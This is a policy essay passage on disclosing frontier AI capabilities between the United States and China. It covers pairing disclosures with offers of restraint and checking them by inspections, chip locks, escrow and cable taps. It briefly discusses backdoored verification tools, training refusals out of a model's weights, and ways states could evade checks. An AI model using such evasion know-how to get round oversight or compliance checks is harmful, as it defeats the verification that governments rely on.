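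Although Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, RAND's commentary argues that a lead of even a few months could be important if AI progress became much faster. It considers risk management and incident reporting safer subjects for cooperation. Americans might even learn from China about incident reporting, which all three Chinese regulations on AI systems in force in early 2025 required in some form. These are good reasons to keep methods out of the reports, but much weaker reasons to withhold a test score or a figure for computing power.

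Deception is a harder problem, because some advocates of disclosure recommend it. Green and Long describe how, in the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union know that American stealth technology worked, while apparently feeding it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Mahnken discusses revealing a capability selectively so that rivals spend money on defences against something they only partly understand. Chinese strategists can read these proposals too, and may suspect that an American disclosure is meant to mislead them.

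A state cannot safely use the same disclosure to mislead a rival and to reassure it. If Beijing found one false figure in an American report, it would doubt the accompanying promise too. It is less damaging for a government to say openly that its report excludes, for example, methods and military sites, because the rival would then know where the gaps were.

Laboratories may also mislead their own government by omission. Ding recommends combining voluntary public warnings with mandatory, confidential records of safety tests. An oversight body or outside evaluator would hold the records and could see which findings the laboratories had not made public.

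Bucknall and colleagues warn that a country helping to develop the tools for checking reports might insert a hidden weakness in them, which would let it appear to comply when it did not. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to look for flaws.

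## Which offers of restraint could accompany a disclosure, and how could they be checked?

The pairings that worked during the Cold War mostly addressed what the rival feared. A disclosure about frontier AI could make a rival fear an attack, permanent inferiority, exclusion from the benefits of AI or a serious accident. An offer that eases one of these fears may not ease the others. For example, if Beijing expects to fall behind permanently, an American offer to share safety research is unlikely to change its plans.

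### Fear of attack

The simplest offer is a promise to put certain targets off limits. Washington could promise to keep its AI systems out of China's nuclear command network, and not to use them in peacetime against power grids, water supplies or hospitals. A benign US government would lose little by keeping this promise beyond some access for its spies, but a hostile one would give up its best chance of disarming China or crippling its economy.

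But a hostile government could also make the promise and break it, and nobody can reliably detect this today. Hackers work in secret, and a victim that finds an intruder in its network often can't tell spying from preparation for sabotage. Each side suspects the other, and Patell and Guest note that hackers such as Volt Typhoon, a group that American agencies link to the Chinese state, may already be able to cut the power to important American military data centres.

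A government can make a promise of restraint more believable by giving up some of the means to break it. If American agencies told software makers about flaws they could have used against Chinese power stations, a later, hostile American government would have to find new ones. Chinese engineers could test the repairs themselves, but the agencies could still cheat by keeping the best flaws secret.

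Mazarr proposes that a state behind in AI could promise not to attack the leader's AI facilities. A hostile state would give up its main way of keeping others from getting ahead, while a benign one would lose some insurance against a hostile leader. Satellites would show a bombed data centre, but covert sabotage might look like an ordinary failure in a training run.

### Rules written into the models

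Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how they want their AI to behave. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. A model that followed this rule would refuse to help threaten another state's survival. The government could also adopt a public process for changing the rule, require an audit whenever anyone removed it, and allow very few people to use versions without it.

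A benign government would lose little by adopting these rules, but a hostile one could get around them without much difficulty. Developers cannot yet make models follow rules reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can train the refusals out. China could read the published rule but could not tell whether an American intelligence agency had a version of the model without it. A model that obeyed the rule might also help build a successor that did not. Patell and Guest warn against making such a rule permanent, because developers may need to correct mistakes in a model's goals.

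Agreeing on the wording would also be difficult. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and might want the rule to stop American models from helping to defend the island, which Washington would be very unlikely to accept.

A more speculative idea is to build the restriction into weapons. *Active shields* are weapons with a lock that lets them fire only in response to an attack. To be reassured, China would have to verify the lock, know that most American weapons had one, and trust that nobody could fool the sensors into detecting a false attack. A lock that disables a missile when it enters a certain territory would be simpler, because it only has to determine where the missile is.

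### Fear of falling behind for good

The leading country could limit the computing power it uses in training, limit its use of AI to do AI research, or promise to pause once a model passed an agreed threshold. Even a benign country would lose a lot by doing this, since its companies would give up sales and it would give up part of its lead. A hostile country would lose more, because it was counting on that lead to coerce others. A rival that could check these offers would therefore learn something about the leading country's intentions. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying that he did not know whether the United States would pause, partly because China might not.

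Limits on computing power are the easiest to check. Under the system Barnett describes, governments would ban training runs above a threshold, gather large clusters of chips in monitored data centres and track new chips from the few factories that make them. A state could evade the limit by hiding chips or by splitting a training run among many small clusters. Better algorithms would also weaken the limit, and even at the slowest rate of progress Barnett cites, the threshold would have to fall by two thirds every year to stay as strict.

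Limits on research are much harder to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers came up with about half of these innovations using less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a state that cheated would still need bigger, more visible tests to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

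If AI systems take over most of this research, a government could hide it more easily, because copies of a program are harder to find than people. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people. Hidden research is also a problem for a pause, because inspectors might confirm that the largest data centres had stopped training while small teams kept improving the algorithms for the next run.

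### Limits built into chips

With *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, the chips themselves would enforce a limit. In the design that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe, a secure processor monitors what goes into and out of an AI chip and blocks forbidden computations. It could stop a training run that exceeded an agreed size or continued before the model had passed a required safety test. A chip would disable itself if somebody tampered with it. An agreed group of governments could update the rules, and the design would be public so that each country could check it for flaws.

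A benign leader would lose little beyond what it gave up by accepting the limit. To evade the limit, a hostile leader would have to gather enough chips without the device, by keeping old ones or secretly making new ones. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take "several years" to develop. China is also trying to build its own chips and would be unlikely to accept a lock that American companies controlled.

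### Chips held abroad

A leading state could also leave something valuable with a third party and forfeit the deposit if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest think chips would suit such an *escrow*. The United States could house a large number of them in a country it did not control and go on using them remotely. If the United States used its AI to threaten another state's survival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A deposit of money would work less well, because the United States would eventually want it back and could wait until then to attack.

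A benign government and a hostile one would both pay for the buildings and accept some risk of theft, but only the hostile one would expect to lose the chips. The host could already count the chips today. The United States could evade the penalty by building replacements at home or by taking the chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that a host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the United States would have to strike two targets at once.

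Setting the size of the deposit is harder, because an amount that Congress would approve today may be trivial to a country with powerful AI. Patell and Guest even mention depositing prized historical artefacts, because AI would not make them more abundant. Choosing a host would also be difficult, because American officials would worry about putting advanced chips in any country that Beijing trusted enough to hold them.

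### Fear of exclusion

A leader could offer a rival access to its models, help with defences, or a share of the economic benefits. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest subsidised access to advanced models for states that agree not to develop their own.

A leader that gave a rival access to its models would lose some commercial advantage, and the rival might misuse the models or train its own systems on their answers. A hostile leader might still accept these risks to make the rival depend on a service the leader could switch off, so an offer of access is weak evidence of good intentions. The rival could easily check that the service worked, but not whether it was getting the best version.

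Help with defences is harder for the sender to take back, since a repaired program stays repaired. A leader could also pay its rival, but a model of technology races gives reason to expect such payments to fail.

### Trading technology for restraint

In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a bargain in which a leader shares some technology and a laggard gives up the race for a more dangerous kind. In their model, two states decide in each period whether to spend a fixed amount on AI research. Research may produce a discovery, but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery by the leading state might be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a benefit and the loser a loss in every later period.

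Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, cooperation ends for good. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer accidents.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. Every discovery the leader shares therefore costs it 0.45 per period. Winning the race is worth 1 per period and losing it costs 4. The states' choices then depend on the gap:

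- If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race, because it has a good chance of overtaking.
- If it is two discoveries behind, both states accept the bargain.
- If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses to share, because it will probably win anyway.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it depends on high stakes. If the penalty for losing were only 1 per period, the leader in this example would refuse to share at any gap. Where ordinary discoveries are worth much less, a wide enough gap prevents a race, because a laggard that is far behind gives up or accepts a deal.

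In the model, paying the laggard to stop research may not work, because the gap would grow until the leader no longer needed to pay. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Sharing technology instead keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to resume the race.

The bargain can sometimes hold without inspection. A laggard that could do research secretly may still decide that the research isn't worth the expense if transformative AI is far off or accidents are very harmful. A leader that could hide its discoveries might instead share one discovery at regular intervals. But if bad luck left the leader with nothing new to share, the laggard would think the leader was cheating.

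A capability disclosure could make such a bargain possible or ruin it by changing what the two states believe about the gap between them. In the example, a laggard that learned it was only one discovery behind would start racing, and a leader that learned it was three ahead would stop sharing. The bargain also leaves the leader with transformative AI and the laggard with the loss of 4 per period, so China would still need a believable promise about what the United States would do after winning. The model also leaves out sabotage and war, which a desperate laggard might consider.

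Sharing backfires when it helps the recipient do what it promised not to do. Fuhrmann's study of nuclear agreements found that civilian nuclear aid did this in some cases. Stafford and Trager point out that, in the same study, countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's 1974 nuclear test, most major suppliers gave aid only to countries that joined nonproliferation agreements, and the prospect of aid persuaded some to join. Conditions and inspections therefore seem to matter a lot. With AI, sharing access to a finished model is probably safer than sharing the methods for building one, which a laggard could use to catch up.

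### Fear of accidents

An AI accident could also start a conflict if the country it harmed mistook it for an attack. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks sweeping agreements may be unrealistic while trust is so low. Xiao would start with technical exchanges on how to evaluate safety, exercises that rehearse system failures, talks on terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols and research on verification especially suitable for cooperation between rivals.

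A hostile government would give up about as little as a benign one by offering to share safety methods or test models jointly, because neither wants an accident. Such offers are therefore poor evidence of intentions, but they are useful even between states that distrust each other. Each country could see whether the other took part in a joint test, but not whether it used the safety methods at home or had brought an older model and kept its best one hidden.

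Some safety methods are easier to share than others. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the nuclear weapon locks the United States shared with the Soviet Union were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. A safeguard that depends on how a particular model works would be harder to share without revealing the model's secrets.

### What can inspectors check today?

Visits to data centres are the most practical method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, although they need many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can count chips and see whether they are running. But Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that computations leave no physical trace, whereas a nuclear inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Nuclear inspectors can also time their visits by calculating how long a country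 would need to make material for one bomb, but nobody can predict AI progress that well.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares several ways of checking the computations themselves. The table combines them with the other methods.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits and satellite images | Where large data centres are and what they hold | Usable now | Misses small or secret sites |
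| Switching chips off | That declared chips are idle | Usable now | Stops useful work too |
| Statistical checks | That declared work probably took place | Cheap, but not proof | May miss a careful cheat |
| Secure areas on chips | That a chip ran approved software | Fast | Both countries must trust the chip's maker |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a claim is true, without revealing the data | Narrow uses only | Very expensive for large models |
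| Taps on data cables | That data leaving a site match declared work | Designed but not built as of June 2026 | Covers only the cables with taps |
| FlexHEGs | That chips cannot do forbidden work | Perhaps several years away | Chips without the device |

The cable taps are promising because they do not need a processor that both countries trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting them on every wire between a data centre and the outside world. The taps compute a *hash* of all the data that pass, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later pick some of the fingerprints and demand the original data, which go to a secure facility for checking. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

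If 1% of the records come from forbidden work and the auditor picks 300 at random, the chance of catching at least one of those records is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that the facility recognises forbidden work and that nobody carries the results out on a disk.

Older methods can help find secret projects. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, resident inspectors and rewards for whistleblowers. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no member has ever used this right.

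Governments have many proposals to choose from. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements and mentions a single source with up to a hundred measures. But the strictest audits, which involve short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes gathering AI chips at declared sites. It argues that the only other feasible option is to destroy the chips, because their current security is weak.

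Declaring sites would also give a rival a list of targets, so the best checks for a first offer are those the rival can carry out on its own territory.

### A hypothetical package from Washington

Suppose an American company builds a model that finds and exploits flaws in the software of power stations and factories much faster than human experts can. The US government decides to tell the Chinese government about the model before the company announces it.

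1. *Disclosure.* American officials and engineers brief a small Chinese team in confidence. They give the model's score on a test that both countries use and a rough figure for computing power, but withhold methods and unrepaired flaws. The Chinese team brings programs with hidden flaws of its own and watches the model find them.
2. *First step.* The United States has already told software makers about 200 serious flaws in programs that both countries use, and the repairs are ready. It promises not to use the model against China's nuclear command network, or against civilian infrastructure in peacetime.
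3. *Check.* Chinese engineers test the repairs on their own computers. They cannot verify the promise about targets, but if they find a suspicious intruder they can ask about it through the incident channel. Washington promises a technical answer within 48 hours.
4. *Reply.* Washington invites China to make the same promise within 60 days and to report flaws of similar seriousness. If it does, both countries will take a second step, which is to let inspectors visit one large data centre in each country and to pause training of their most advanced cyber models for three months.
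5. *No reply.* The United States keeps its promise about nuclear command, because an attack there could start a war that it does not want either. It takes no second step, continues to strengthen its own networks and repeats the offer once after six months.

Beijing initially puts the probability that the United States is hostile at 0.5. If it thinks a benign United States would take the first step with probability 0.8 and a hostile one with probability 0.3, seeing the step lowers its estimate to about 0.27, just below the 0.3 at which the rival in the first worked example stopped racing. But Beijing may suspect that Washington kept the most useful flaws for itself, and so might think a hostile United States would have taken the step with probability 0.5. In that case, its estimate falls only to 0.38.

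Washington could do better by also reporting flaws in Chinese-made control software that American companies don't use. Repairing these would protect only China, so a hostile government would be very reluctant to report them. If a benign government had a 0.7 probability of reporting them and a hostile one 0.1, Beijing's suspicion would fall to about 0.13. Critics in Congress would ask why the government was defending Chinese factories.

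This package mainly addresses the fear of attack. Chinese companies would still want to build a similar model for commercial reasons, and they would learn from the briefing that it was possible. At most, Washington could reasonably hope that Beijing would not order a military crash programme or consider sabotage.

### If China makes the disclosure

If a Chinese company built the model first, Beijing could use the same sequence, but American officials would have different fears. They count on their country's lead for protection, so they would feel less safe on learning that China had caught up or moved ahead, even if they believed every promise.

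China's most visible option would be to keep the model's weights private, since Chinese companies often publish theirs. Anybody could check whether the weights were online. But keeping them private, like Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos, would reveal little about the government's intentions.

Beijing could offer stronger evidence by giving American companies the technical details they need to find and remove Chinese hackers from their networks. A government that planned to sabotage American infrastructure would lose its preparations by doing this. Beijing denies such operations, so it might pass on the details as ordinary security research, without saying who was responsible. American engineers could check the details against their own systems within days.

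China would probably resist visits to its data centres more than the United States would, because it has more to lose from a list of their locations. China could start with a joint test in a third country instead. In return, it might ask Washington for a promise about targets and a delay in new chip controls. Washington could easily match the promise, but the delay would be much harder to get, and including it in the first request could give Congress a reason to reject everything.

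### Testing the two packages

A new American president might abandon the promise, although the repairs would remain. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over covert action. A president must normally tell the intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving such an operation and before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight congressional leaders, or report afterwards and explain the delay. Narrowing these exceptions would make it harder for a new president to abandon the promise in secret. China changes leaders less often, but it has no independent legislature to object if its leaders change their minds. An irreversible first step by either country is therefore better reassurance than a promise.

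A leak might end the offer within a week if newspapers reported that Washington had briefed Beijing before telling Congress. The administration should therefore brief congressional leaders first and have a public statement ready. A leak about unrepaired flaws would be more dangerous because criminals could use them at once, so the repairs must come before the briefing. If China's disclosure leaked, American politicians might demand new chip controls before diplomats had discussed the offer. Beijing could reduce this risk by publishing its promise and first repairs on the day of the briefing.

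The American promise covers only the government's own use of the model. If the company sold access to a customer who then attacked a Chinese power station, Beijing might suspect Washington of involvement. Before the briefing, the government would need a binding agreement with the company that limits customers' access and requires records of how they use the model. It would also need a plan for other companies that reach the same capability a few months later, so the promise should cover a type of capability rather than one named model. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but a single employee could still put the weights online.

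A rival could use a pause to catch up. The first step contains no pause, so a rival could gain only the repairs and the news that such a model is possible. The second step is riskier. If the United States were eight months ahead and paused for three while China cheated by working at full speed, the lead would shrink to five months. If China were two months ahead and the United States cheated in the same way, China would fall a month behind. China could therefore risk a pause of only a few weeks. Inspectors at one large data centre could confirm that training had stopped there, but they would learn nothing about other sites or small experiments. The pause should therefore end automatically after three months, and neither country should agree to a longer one until it has better ways to check.
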